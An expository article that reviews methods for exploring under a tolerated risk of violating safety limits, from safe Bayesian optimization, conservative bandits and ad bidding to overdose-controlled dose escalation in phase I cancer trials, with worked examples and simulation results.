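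Before each trial, VABO rules out every setting whose probability of exceeding the remaining budget is above a small threshold, ε. It then tests whichever of the other settings has the best expected improvement, weighted by the probability that it stays within the limit. If the model is right, the probability of completing all T trials within budget is at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. For 90 percent confidence over 20 trials, ε has to be about half a percent.

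The remaining budget in effect raises the temperature limit. With all 10 units left, a setting qualifies if its predicted temperature plus about 2.6 standard deviations is at most 3.2 degrees over the limit. After a trial that goes two degrees over, six units remain and the allowance shrinks to 2.4 degrees. With a budget of zero, the allowance is also zero and the rule resembles SafeOpt's.

Xu and colleagues included a zero-failure method in their comparison, the version of SafeOpt used in the quadrotor flights. With a budget of 10, VABO cut power use by about 9 percent from the best starting setting in 20 steps, and it improved much faster than SafeOpt. An ordinary constrained optimizer improved slightly more slowly than VABO, and its violation costs were more than ten times the budget.

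VABO beat SafeOpt even with a violation budget of zero, so the violations alone don't explain its lead. Xu and colleagues' explanation is that VABO, unlike SafeOpt, enlarges its safe region only when that helps to reduce power use. Raising the budget from 10 to 20 brought little further benefit. The first few violations may help much more than later ones, as in the egg-drop problem, but this evidence comes from one simulated machine.

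### Holding a violation rate

VABO's limit depends on its model, so violations can exceed the budget if the model is wrong. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) avoids this dependence by reacting to the violations that occur. Online conformal prediction widens a model's error bounds when they have been wrong too often and narrows them when they have held. Zhang and colleagues apply it to β, the number of standard deviations between SafeOpt's prediction and its bounds.

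The user chooses a target α, the largest acceptable share of violations in T trials. The algorithm keeps a running score, e, and updates it after every trial:

new e = e + η × (v − a), with a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η) / (T − 1).

Here v is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, e₁ is the starting score, and a is the target corrected for the length of the run. The algorithm then sets β to the number of standard deviations around the mean that encloses a share of a normal distribution equal to the score e. A score of 0.9 gives a β of 1.64. When the score is zero or below, β is 0, and the algorithm accepts any setting that its model predicts to be safe, even barely. When the score is 1 or above, β is infinite, and the algorithm accepts only the settings known to be safe from the start.

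In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, T was 50, α was 30 percent and η was 2. If e starts at zero, a is 0.28, so a violation adds 1.45 to e and a safe trial subtracts 0.55. A violation at the start therefore raises e to 1.45, which makes β infinite and forces the next trial back to a known safe setting. Over three safe trials, e falls to 0.90, 0.35 and then below zero, while β falls to 1.6, 0.45 and 0, so the algorithm takes as much risk as before within four trials of the violation.

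No violation can happen while e is 1 or more, so e can never rise far above 1. Because e is the number of violations minus a fixed allowance per trial, this also limits the number of violations. The guarantee holds for any function and any kernel, even a badly chosen one, but it requires at least one safe setting and an exact report of every violation. For noisy measurements, Zhang and colleagues count near misses as violations and need a bound on the noise. The total allowance, Tα, must also be more than one violation, because the algorithm becomes more cautious only after a violation. A 1 percent target therefore requires more than 100 trials.

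Zhang and colleagues also give a rare estimate of how much an optimizer gains from being allowed some violations. On an artificial problem where SafeOpt's model was correct, SafeOpt reached about 83 percent of the best possible value in 20 trials without a violation. The conformal method, which was allowed to violate the limit in up to 10 percent of trials, or two of the 20, reached 84.5 percent, a gain of about one and a half percentage points.

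The conformal method was more useful when the model was wrong. With a badly chosen kernel, SafeOpt's violation rate stayed above 30 percent for much of the run, while the conformal method kept to its 30 percent target and found a slightly better setting. In a test on film recommendations, where a rating below four stars out of five counted as a violation, SafeOpt missed its target of zero, while the conformal method met each of its targets. On the artificial problem, higher target violation rates led to better results because the algorithm spent less time confined to its starting settings.

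### Comparing with a treatment nobody received

Some safety limits are relative. A new drug may have to work at least nearly as well as standard care would have worked for the same patient, and nobody can observe that. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, extend the conformal method to such cases. From earlier patients, they calculate an upper bound U that the outcome under standard care exceeds with probability at most ε. The safety score of a trial is then

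q = Y − U + ω,

where Y is the observed outcome and ω is the shortfall the user will tolerate. A negative q counts as a violation.

Suppose a new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 10 points. The model predicts a reduction of 9 under standard care, with an upper bound of 14, and the tolerance is 3. The score is −1, so the algorithm records a violation even though the new drug probably did better. The algorithm can also miss a real violation, because the true outcome under standard care occasionally exceeds the upper bound. To allow for these missed violations, Avery and colleagues lower the target from α to (α − ε)/(1 − ε). With an ε of 1 percent, a target of 5 percent becomes about 4 percent. If the limit involves four such estimates, the target falls to about 1 percent.

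In simulated chemical reactions and film recommendations, the recorded violations stayed below the 10 percent target, and only a few of them were real. This caution makes the algorithm fall back on standard care more often when U is high or the tolerance is small. The extension also brings back an assumption that Zhang and colleagues had removed, that the earlier patients resemble the new ones or the algorithm corrects for the differences. When Avery and colleagues changed the simulated population partway through a run without correcting for it, the guarantee on U failed.

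### Moving away from a safe policy by a measured amount

The conformal method corrects itself after violations, whereas the capping procedure of Prinster and colleagues estimates a new policy's risk before anyone uses it. For each action, the combined policy takes the smaller of p₁ and c × p₀, where p₁ is the new policy's probability of picking that action, p₀ is the safe policy's probability, and c is the cap. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

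The following example has three actions that break the constraint 1, 5 and 40 percent of the time.

| Policy | Action A (1% risk) | Action B (5% risk) | Action C (40% risk) | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.8% |
| Combined, c = 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 4.8% |
| Combined, c = 10 | 33% | 50% | 17% | 9.5% |
| New policy | 20% | 30% | 50% | 21.7% |

With a tolerance of 5 percent, a cap of 2 is acceptable and a cap of 10 is not. In practice nobody knows the true risks, so the procedure has to estimate the average. It can apply the cap by drawing actions from one policy and rejecting some of them, so the same two policies can serve users with different tolerances without retraining.

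The situations the safe policy faced must resemble those the new policy will face. Prinster and colleagues proved their guarantee for exact weights on the past data, but those weights take too long to compute, so their experiments used approximations.

### Why an average does not protect a single trial

In the example with a cap of 2, the average risk is within the 5 percent tolerance, but the policy chooses action C one time in twenty, and action C fails 40 percent of the time. Using action A often lowers the average, but it does not reduce the risk to a person who receives action C.

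A limit on the average violation rate over time does not limit the risk of any single trial. When Zhang and colleagues' score falls to zero, their algorithm may test a setting that its model gives a 50 percent chance of failing. It then meets the target by testing more cautiously, which does not help anyone affected by the earlier trial. The violations may also fall on the same people, since a treatment that always harms one particular patient in ten and never harms the others meets a 10 percent limit exactly. The rate also counts every violation equally, however severe. Avery and colleagues themselves warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

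Protecting each trial separately requires stronger assumptions or, as Prinster and colleagues note, more conservative bounds. VABO limits the likely damage of each trial, but only as far as its model is reliable. The conformal method does not depend on a reliable model because it guarantees only that there will not be too many violations by the end of the run.

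## An advertising bidder allowed to miss its target slightly

A tolerance can limit the size of each violation instead of the number of violations. An advertiser who wants ten dollars of revenue for every dollar spent may not mind getting $9.95 on some days, but would be alarmed to get $5. Castiglioni, Nuara and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of tolerance in *Safe Online Bid Optimization with Return-On-Investment and Budget Constraints subject to Uncertainty*. They ran the same bidding algorithm with several tolerances, so their results show how much more it earned with each increase.

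### The bidder's task

Each day the bidder sets a bid for each of five advertisements. Higher bids bring more clicks and cost more. The bidder tries to maximize revenue within two daily limits: revenue must be at least λ times spending, and spending must not exceed a budget. It does not know in advance how many clicks a bid will bring or what they will cost, so it estimates both by fitting Gaussian processes to the results of earlier days.

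Castiglioni and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always do well on both revenue and safety. Suppose a profitable bid has a return either exactly on the target or slightly below it. The learner can't tell these two cases apart with any realistic amount of noisy data, so it will use the bid equally often in both. If it uses the bid on more than half the days, it breaks the limit on most days when the return is below the target, and if it uses the bid less often, it gives up more than half the available revenue when the return is on the target.

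Their strict algorithm favours safety by evaluating each combination of bids with a low estimate of revenue and a high estimate of cost. If no combination qualifies, it falls back on bids known to be acceptable, using bids of zero if necessary. The relaxed version is the same algorithm with the target lowered from λ to λ − ψ, where ψ is the tolerance. With a target of 10, tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 allow the return to fall to 9.95, 9.90 and 9.85.

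Such small tolerances can matter because the algorithm applies them to its pessimistic estimates. Suppose it expects a combination of bids to earn 840, give or take 18, and to cost 80, give or take 3. The expected return is 10.5, but the pessimistic one is 822/83, or about 9.904. The strict algorithm rejects these bids, while one with a tolerance of 0.10 accepts them. The bids will probably meet the original target, and using them narrows the estimates, so they may soon qualify under the strict rule too.

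### What each tolerance earned

Castiglioni and colleagues compared tolerances of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 in a simulated 60-day campaign, with 100 runs each. The best bids had a return comfortably above the target of 10. With any of the three positive tolerances, the algorithm earned clearly more revenue in the first 20 days than it did with zero tolerance. The few misses came mostly near the start, and at least about 90 percent of runs met the target on any given day. The paper shows revenue only in plots, so the exact gain from each tolerance is unclear.

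A larger experiment covered ten simulated campaigns of 57 days, with targets between 10 and 14, and gave exact figures for every tolerance except 0.15. The best permitted bids in these campaigns had a return exactly on the target. The table averages the ten campaigns and includes an optimistic bidder, which applies the original limits to a high estimate of revenue and a low estimate of cost.

| Bidder | Revenue compared with strict | Days below target | Range across campaigns |
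|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | – | 2% | 0–4% |
| Tolerance 0.05 | +16% | 4.5% | 0–21% |
| Tolerance 0.10 | +38% | 60% | 7–94% |
| Optimistic | +77% | 99% | 98–100% |

The first increase in tolerance raised revenue by 16 percent with a small increase in misses. The second raised revenue by a further 19 percent, but the bidder then missed its target on most days. The misses were probably tiny, since the algorithm is designed to keep the return within 0.10 of the target. At a return of 9.90 instead of 10, an advertiser spends $101 instead of $100 to bring in $1,000 of revenue. The optimistic bidder has no such guarantee, and it overspent its budget on 60 percent of days, which the other three never did.

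Most of the extra revenue probably came from bids that the strict algorithm had been too pessimistic to use, because lowering the target by 1 percent would by itself allow only a few percent more revenue in a typical campaign. Both relaxed bidders had the same percentage lead over the strict one in the second half of the run as in the first.

How long the bidder keeps missing its target depends on where the best bids lie. If they are well above the target, the tolerance mainly helps the bidder find them sooner, and the misses become rarer. But when the best bids are right on the target, a bidder that maximizes revenue has a reason to stay just below it, using the tolerance permanently instead of only while it learns.

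The theory matches these simulations only loosely. It guarantees that the strict algorithm will average less than one violation per run, but the simulated average was slightly more than one (2 percent of 57 days), perhaps because the bidder had to estimate its model's parameters from data. The relaxed version did better than the theory guarantees. In a campaign with a target of 10, the average daily loss of revenue is guaranteed to shrink toward zero only if the tolerance is at least about 1.8, but a tolerance of 0.05 was enough to come close to the best permitted revenue.

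A tolerance can be phased out over time. In *Adaptive Budgeted Multi-Armed Bandits for IoT with Dynamic Resource Constraints*, Vaishnav, Donta and Magnússon (2025) simulated a battery-powered transmitter that could initially exceed its energy limit in up to half of all rounds, and the permitted share then fell steadily to zero. They proved that total violations grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the proof assumes a permissive period of fixed length, and in their simulation that period lasted for the whole run.

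### Saving up before exploring

The bidder's limits apply to each day separately, so a good day cannot make up for a bad one. A learner has more freedom if the limit applies to its total earnings. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) studied this case in *Conservative Bandits*. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it picks. Their example is a company that wants to try new website content but cannot afford to be more than 10 percent behind its usual revenue at any time.

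If μ₀ is the average reward of the usual choice, the default, and α is the share the learner may give up, the constraint after every round t is

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

where μ(s) is the average reward of the option chosen in round s. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the learner's allowance. In each round, the algorithm picks the option that could plausibly be the best. It then checks whether the allowance would stay at or above zero if every new option were only as good as its lower confidence bound. If not, it plays the default.

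Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and α is 10 percent, so the learner must average at least 0.45. Each round of the default adds 0.05 to the allowance. An untried option might earn nothing, so trying it could use up 0.45 of that allowance. The learner therefore plays the default nine times and tries something new in round 10. If that trial doesn't raise the option's lower bound above zero, the learner needs nine more default rounds before the next trial.

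The learner can try other options more often once it has evidence. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds, 100 of them trials of one option, that option's lower bound rises to 0.4. The algorithm recalculates its whole account and credits all 100 trials with 0.4 each. This adds 40 to the allowance, enough for 88 worst-case trials of other options.

With K new options and n rounds, an ordinary bandit algorithm has a regret of about √(nK), ignoring constants and logarithms. The conservative version adds about K/(αμ₀). For four options and the values above, the extra regret is about 80, while the ordinary regret is about 200 over 10,000 rounds and 2,000 over a million. The constraint therefore matters less in longer runs. Halving α doubles the extra regret. Wu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of this order in the worst case. A simpler plan, saving the whole allowance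 before trying anything new, does much worse because it multiplies the ordinary regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 here.

In practice, much of the added regret comes from poor estimates rather than from the constraint. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) gave one version of the algorithm the true value of its allowance, and its regret was almost as low as that of an unconstrained learner. The ordinary version was far too cautious because its lower bounds were loose. Tighter bounds and a better choice among the safe options cut its regret by more than half on every simulated problem. Checking the constraint only at set intervals also helped, since the learner could explore in between and recover before the next check.

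Playing the default can also waste a chance to learn. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies systems that show a user two items and record which one they prefer. Showing the default item twice is safe but provides no information, so the paper's algorithm pairs it with an item of uncertain quality. The constraint counts only the better item of each pair, so the algorithm still learns when it has no allowance left.

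### Spending the allowance early

A learner with an allowance has to decide when to use it. Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, studied a search that tests all the options, discards the worse half and repeats until one remains. They limited the total shortfall against a known baseline. Tests in the early rounds add the most shortfall on average because the poor options are still in the pool, so their algorithm can give each round a share of the allowance in proportion to the number of options left. With 16 options, the four rounds get 53, 27, 13 and 7 percent. Nouli and colleagues found that using more of the allowance early in this way matched or beat an equal split, but they warn that using too much too soon may leave too little to tell the last few close options apart.

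In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, Wei, Liu and Ying (2023) go further and argue that a learner should explore boldly at the start because this makes most later periods safer. Their learner repeats an H-step task for K episodes. It does not know a safe action for any situation, so it cannot save up an allowance by playing a default, and some violations are unavoidable.

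Their algorithm uses optimistic estimates of each action's reward and safety. If an action looks unsafe even on the optimistic estimate, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from its estimated reward. The weight of this penalty is at least k in episode k and rises further with each violation. A high estimated reward can outweigh the penalty in early episodes but almost never in later ones.

When safety depends linearly on the d features that describe a situation and an action, the bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

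| | Upper bound for the algorithm | Lower bound for any algorithm, on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | √(d³H⁴K) | Hd√(HK) |
| Total violation | H√(dK) | √(HK) |

The total violation adds up the size of every breach, and safe steps cannot cancel unsafe ones. Both upper bounds grow with the square root of K, the number of episodes. Running a hundred times as many episodes therefore raises the bound on total violation tenfold but lowers the bound on average violation per episode to a tenth.

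Wei and colleagues tested the algorithm over 1,000 episodes on a simulated frozen lake, a ten-by-ten grid with hazards. It earned about as much reward as a learner that ignored the hazards, with far fewer violations. But they did not compare it with a cautious learner that knew some safe actions, so the experiment doesn't show that bolder learning works better when a safe default exists. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because only Wu and colleagues assume such a default.

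Under a bound on total violation, harm in the first episode counts the same as harm in the last. That is reasonable for wasted advertising money, since the advertiser can recover from the loss and also gets the later profit, and for a simulation, where a learner that hits a hazard loses a point and carries on. It is much harder to defend when an early violation causes permanent injury, or when the people harmed will not benefit from the later, safer periods, as may happen to the first patients in a drug trial. Wei and colleagues mention self-driving cars and healthcare as applications, but a square-root bound would allow many early accidents there.

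### Low losses or precise estimates

Even a learner that uses its allowed risk well cannot gain every kind of knowledge while keeping losses low. In *CLIP-OGD*, Dai, Gradu and Harshaw (2023) studied experiments that assign one of two treatments to each participant in turn and adjust the odds as results come in. To keep participants' losses low, the experiment should soon give almost everyone the treatment that seems better, but it has to keep using both to measure the difference between them precisely.

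Suppose results under the two treatments average zero, vary equally and are uncorrelated. If only 1 percent of participants get the worse treatment, the variance of the estimated difference is about 50 times what it would be with an even split, so the experiment would need about 50 times as many participants to be equally precise.

Dai and colleagues proved a general version of this conflict. If an algorithm guarantees that total losses to participants grow no faster than T^q, where T is the number of participants and q is less than 1, then for some sequences of outcomes the variance of its estimate shrinks no faster than 1/T^q. In an ordinary experiment it shrinks as 1/T. Many good bandit algorithms have a q of about one half, so halving the standard error would take 16 times as many participants, compared with four times as many in an ordinary experiment.

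The conflict matters less to someone who only needs to find the best option. An advertiser can drop a poor bid without learning exactly how poor it was, but a medical researcher who has to report how much better a new drug is than the old one must keep giving some patients the treatment that looks worse.

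## A fluorouracil trial that doses patients up to a stated chance of overdose

Escalation with overdose control is a method for choosing doses in the first human trials of a cancer drug. Each patient gets the dose that has a stated chance, often 25 percent, of being too high. Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced the method in *Cancer phase I clinical trials* (1998) and used it in a trial of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, in patients with solid tumours. Statisticians have since simulated that trial many times, and their results show how much researchers learn when they take more or less risk with patients.

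Most drugs are first tested in humans in phase I trials, which give low doses to healthy volunteers. Cancer drugs are often too toxic for that, so the participants are usually patients whose standard treatments have stopped working. Doctors generally assume that a higher dose will do more against the tumour and cause more side effects. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, point out that benefits take months or years to measure, whereas a treatment cycle lasts three to six weeks. Phase I cancer trials therefore choose doses by their side effects.

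### Toxicities and overdoses

A *dose-limiting toxicity* is a side effect severe enough, by the trial's own definition, to count against raising the dose. In one trial that Tighiouart and Rogatko describe, it meant a grade 4 blood disorder or a grade 3 effect elsewhere in the body, on the US National Cancer Institute's scale, within the first three weeks. Hair loss, nausea and vomiting did not count. The *maximum tolerated dose*, or MTD, is the dose at which a chosen share θ of patients would have such a toxicity:

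P(toxicity | dose = MTD) = θ.

The fluorouracil trial set θ at one third. Investigators choose a lower share if the toxicity could be fatal and a higher one if it is reversible.

An overdose is any dose above the MTD, whether or not it makes the patient ill. A patient who gets exactly the MTD still has a one-in-three chance of a toxicity, and a slightly higher dose raises that chance slightly. The trial therefore has two risk tolerances. The first, θ, is the chance of a toxicity at the MTD, and the second, the feasibility bound α, is the highest allowed chance that the next patient's dose exceeds the MTD.

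### Three patients at a time

The traditional "3+3" rule has no feasibility bound. Doctors give three patients the lowest dose. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of those three has a dose-limiting toxicity. Once two patients at a dose have had one, escalation stops and the dose below becomes the estimated MTD. *5-Fluorouracil combined with cisplatin via arterial induction for advanced T-stage nasopharyngeal carcinoma* describes another fluorouracil trial, which followed this rule, starting at 200 milligrams per square metre of body surface a day and increasing in steps of 50.

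If a dose causes toxicities in a share p of patients, the chance that the trial moves past it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

Saxena, Rubens and colleagues (2022) use these terms in *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* to calculate how often the rule goes past a given dose. The chance is 71 percent for a dose that harms 20 percent of patients, 43 percent for one that harms a third, and 17 percent for one that harms half. With a target of one third, the rule would therefore stop at a tolerable dose in 29 percent of trials and go past a clearly excessive one in about one trial in six.

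The rule also wastes information, since each decision uses only the last three or six results. Even so, Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando (2025), in *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*, report that simple designs such as 3+3 are still mainstream. Methods that fit a statistical model after each patient find the MTD more accurately, but many practitioners see them as a black box.

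The best known of these is the continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher (1990) proposed in *Continual reassessment method*. It fits a curve of toxicity against dose to the results so far and gives the next patient the current best estimate of the MTD. In the version that later simulations used, this estimate is the average of the MTD's possible values, weighted by their probability. That treats a dose 50 milligrams too high as no worse than one 50 milligrams too low, so the next patient often has around an even chance of an overdose.

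### Dosing up to the bound

Babb and colleagues wanted a method that treats overdoses as worse than underdoses. From earlier studies, they believed that 140 milligrams of fluorouracil per square metre was safe and that the MTD was at most 425. (All doses are in milligrams per square metre.) Their model has two unknowns, the MTD and the chance of a toxicity at 140. Before the trial, they assumed the MTD was equally likely to be anywhere between 140 and 425, and the chance of a toxicity at 140 equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one third.

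The first patient gets 140, and the trial stops if that causes a dose-limiting toxicity. Otherwise, every later patient gets the dose x that satisfies

P(MTD < x | results so far) = α.

The trial used an α of 0.25. A good result at 140 lowers the estimated toxicity at that dose but, under the model's assumptions, does not change the probabilities for the MTD. The second patient's dose is therefore a quarter of the way up the range, at 140 + 0.25 × 285, or about 211.

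A bound of 0.25 is equivalent to weighting overdoses three times as heavily as underdoses. Suppose a dose that is d milligrams too low has a penalty of α × d, and one that is d milligrams too high has a penalty of (1 − α) × d. Raising the dose by one milligram then adds 1 − α to the penalty if the dose is already too high and removes α if it is too low. The expected penalty is lowest where these balance:

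(1 − α) × P(overdose) = α × P(underdose),

which holds when the chance of an overdose is α. The ratio of the two penalties is (1 − α)/α, or 3 when α is 0.25.

*Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials* (Wheeler, 2016) lists the doses from a simulated trial of 40 patients with a true MTD of 300. The first ten patients had no toxicity, and their doses rose from 140 to 211, 243, 261, 276, 290, 300, 311, 319 and 328. The eleventh patient had a toxicity at 336, so the next got 320. Nine of the 40 patients (22.5 percent) got more than 300, which is close to the bound. But the final estimate was still inaccurate, because an unlucky run of toxicities, 17 in all, had lowered the dose to 214 by the last patient, almost 30 percent below the true MTD.

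Every dose after the first is the highest the bound permits, so each patient takes on the full allowed chance of overdose. The main purpose is to treat the patient, since a higher dose should work better. Tighiouart and Rogatko explain that no other method that respects the bound underdoses patients less on average. This is not yet probing, because the information is a by-product of treatment.

In the simulations by Babb and colleagues, the method overdosed fewer patients than a variant of continual reassessment, caused fewer toxicities and estimated the MTD about as accurately. It also gave fewer patients doses that were much too low or severely toxic than simpler up-and-down rules did, and it estimated the MTD better.

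The stated chance of overdose is accurate only if the model is. If the true MTD is above 425, a trial limited to doses up to 425 cannot find it. Tighiouart and Rogatko also report that if two groups of patients tolerate different doses and the model ignores this, the trial overdoses more patients.

In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the method for a trial of the drug OVI-117. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) reports that the FDA asked for limits that would apply whatever the model recommended. The dose could not more than double in one step, or rise by more than half after the first moderate side effect. It could not rise at all if at least a third of the patients at the current level had dose-limiting toxicities. Instead, the trial had to use accelerated titration,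 which treats one patient per dose until a moderate side effect appears and then follows the 3+3 rule.

Rogatko, one of the inventors of overdose control, and colleagues compared it with accelerated titration in simulations. Overdose control always treated more patients near the MTD, and its toxicity rate stayed at or below the target. Some versions of accelerated titration caused toxicities in nearly half the patients when the MTD was low. However, those versions started at a dose equal to the MTD, while overdose control started lower, so the starting dose may explain part of the difference.

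### Raising the bound during the trial

A low bound makes most sense at the start of a trial, when the MTD could be almost anywhere in the range. As results come in, doses far above the MTD become less likely, so many trials raise the bound toward 0.5. A trial of the cancer drug R115777 raised it from 0.3 to 0.5, although after 33 patients the 95 percent interval for the MTD was still about 160 to 536. Raising the bound also keeps the final estimate of the MTD from being much higher than any dose the patients received, which can happen with a fixed bound.

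However, a rising bound can increase the dose just after a patient has had a toxicity. The toxicity lowers the next dose by making lower values of the MTD more likely, while the higher bound raises it. Late in a trial, one more result hardly changes the estimate, so the bound can have the larger effect. In Wheeler's simulated trial, patient 24 had a toxicity at 260. The next patient got 252 with the bound still at 0.25, but would have got more than 260 with a bound of 0.30.

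Statisticians call such a step incoherent. Wheeler proved that a large enough increase in the bound can cause an incoherent step whenever the MTD might still be higher than the current dose. Real trials have used increases of 0.04 or 0.05. In his simulations, increases of this size could cause an incoherent step late in a trial, or much earlier if the trial began with strong assumptions about the MTD.

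Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, repaired the problem by raising the bound only after a patient without a toxicity. After n patients, the bound for the next one is

α = α₀ + (0.5 − α₀) × (n − 1 − number of toxicities so far) / S,

up to a maximum of 0.5. Here α₀ is the starting bound, and S is the number of patients without a toxicity, not counting the first, that it takes to reach 0.5. To get there about halfway through a trial of N patients, they set S to (N/2 − 1) × (1 − θ), which is 12⅔ for 40 patients and a θ of one third.

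If the bound on the chance of overdose starts at 0.10, it rises by about 0.03 with each patient who has no toxicity. After ten patients, two of whom had toxicities, it is 0.32. A toxicity leaves the bound unchanged, so the method never raises the dose after one.

Wheeler and colleagues compared a fixed bound of 0.25 with rising bounds in ten scenarios based on the fluorouracil trial, simulating 1,000 trials of 40 patients in each. The rising bounds gave better estimates of the MTD in nine of the scenarios. When the trial could use only six set doses, their typical errors in those nine scenarios were between 11.5 and 34.9 milligrams, while the fixed bound's errors were mostly around 40 when the median served as the final estimate. Trials with the fixed bound had slightly fewer toxicities, but they also treated the fewest patients at the MTD in eight of the ten scenarios. The extra risk from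 the rising bounds therefore helped some of the trial's own patients as well as later ones.

The exception was a drug that harmed 30 percent of patients at the lowest dose and whose toxicity rose only slowly with dose. For that drug, the fixed bound gave the best estimates because the right dose was near the bottom of the range and a bolder search moved away from it.

The repair made little difference to accuracy. Bounds that rose regardless of toxicities did about as well, and at most 0.42 percent of the increases in those bounds led to an incoherent step. (The printed standard errors would fit percentages a hundred times larger, but the percentages as printed match whole numbers of events.) When any dose was possible, most incoherent steps were between 1 and 11 milligrams, but with six set doses each was 50 milligrams. The repair does remove incoherence, which Wheeler and colleagues consider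 a serious ethical issue.

### Treating this patient or learning for the next

The methods so far choose each dose as if the next patient were the last. Bartroff and Lai (2010), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming and Its Applications*, object that this ignores what the result will teach. The dose that is best for the current patient may reveal little about the MTD, and later patients then get worse doses. They proposed choosing all n doses to minimize

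E[h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ) + g],

where h(x) is the penalty for a dose that is too high or too low, g is the penalty for a wrong final estimate, and E is the expected value.

An exact solution would have to consider every possible course of the trial. Bartroff and Lai approximated it with a technique called rollout. For each possible dose, a computer simulates the rest of the trial many times, using overdose control to choose the later doses, and the patient gets the dose with the lowest total penalty. Researchers are still developing the idea, and *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (2026) includes its own rollout algorithm.

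Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, reduced the problem to two patients. Their simpler method picks the dose x with the lowest value of

E[h(x)] + λ × E[h(x′)],

where x′ is the dose the next patient would get once the result of x is known. The weight λ says how much the future counts. It can be greater than 1 because the next patient stands in for everyone who comes later.

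Suppose a dose of 210 has an expected penalty of 20 for the current patient and 19 for the next. A dose of 230 raises the current patient's expected penalty to 21, but it is more informative, so the next patient's falls to 18.5. If λ, the weight on the next patient's penalty, is 1, the totals are 39 and 39.5, and the method picks 210. If λ is 4, the totals are 96 and 95, and it picks 230. This second choice is probing in the full sense, because the current patient takes a worse dose for the sake of later patients.

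Bartroff and Lai simulated 10,000 fluorouracil trials of 24 patients for each design, drawing a new true MTD and a new toxicity at the lowest dose for each trial. The "probability scale" design in the table penalizes a dose by how far its toxicity rate, rather than the dose itself, is from the target. The error is the root mean square error of the final estimate. (One of the original column headings gives a λ of 0.1, but the text says that the two values were 1 and 4.)

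| Design | Error in estimated MTD | Patients with a toxicity | Patients overdosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual reassessment | 157.3 | 39.1% | 55.6% |
| Overdose control, rising bound | 61.5 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Overdose control, probability scale | 75.8 | 26.6% | 17.5% |
| Forward-looking, λ = 1 | 66.9 | 29.3% | 29.6% |
| Forward-looking, λ = 4 | 58.6 | 29.1% | 27.0% |

The forward-looking design with a λ of 4 had the smallest error and led to fewer toxicities and overdoses than continual reassessment or the rising bound, so learning more did not require more harm here. An informative dose can be below the current best estimate as well as above it, and a forward-looking design can use both.

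The error figures may be wrong, though. Guessing the middle of the range in every trial would give an error of about 82. Continual reassessment should do better when its assumptions are right, as they were here, so its figure of 157.3 probably comes from a mistake in the calculation. For some individual drugs, the printed error is smaller than the printed average bias, which is impossible. The overdose rates look more reliable, because the simulated trials overdosed 37.4 percent of patients, close to the 37.5 percent average of a bound that rises steadily from 0.25 to 0.5.

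The same reasoning suggests that a fixed bound of 0.25 would have overdosed about 25 percent of patients, slightly fewer than the forward-looking design. Bartroff and Lai did not include a fixed bound in this comparison, so their results cannot show that looking ahead is safer than the original method.

The bound also holds only on average across drugs. With the rising bound, the trials overdosed 73 percent of patients when the MTD was 227, 33 percent when it was 269 and none when it was 404. Doctors running a trial have only one drug and do not know which of these cases it resembles.

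The last of these drugs had a very flat toxicity curve, with a 30 percent chance of toxicity even at the lowest dose. For this drug, the forward-looking design with a λ of 1 overdosed 89 percent of patients, and continual reassessment overdosed 94 percent. The overdoses added little harm because, on such a flat curve, even the top dose would cause toxicity in only about 42 percent of patients. Under the forward-looking design, 36 percent of patients had a toxicity, compared with a target of 33 percent. The same number of overdoses could do far more harm on a steep curve.

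Looking ahead also made about one step in seven incoherent, meaning that the design raised the dose after a toxicity or lowered it after a patient had none. Bartroff and Lai show how to forbid such steps, but their table does not include a design that forbids them. Simulations also cannot determine what λ should be, because λ sets how far a trial may worsen one patient's treatment to improve the treatment of others.

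### When the top dose is the right one

A more recent comparison tested whether bold escalation finds the MTD more often. *BE-BOIN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for drugs whose side effects can take months to appear. With a target toxicity rate of 25 percent and the standard formulas, the method raises the dose if the rate at the current level is below about 20 percent and lowers it if the rate is above about 30 percent. While the trial looks for the MTD, additional patients can join at lower doses that already seem safe and show some effect on the disease.

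The method lets the trial continue while some patients are still under observation. For each of them, it estimates the chance that a toxicity will still appear, which shrinks as time passes. As a safeguard, more than half the patients at a dose must normally have finished their observation period before the next group enters the trial. The dose can go up only if the remaining patients at that dose have each completed at least a quarter of theirs. In simulations with a three-month observation period, trials took 49.5 months on average, compared with 64.5 months for a version that waited for every result. The faster version found the MTD almost as often and did not overdose more patients.

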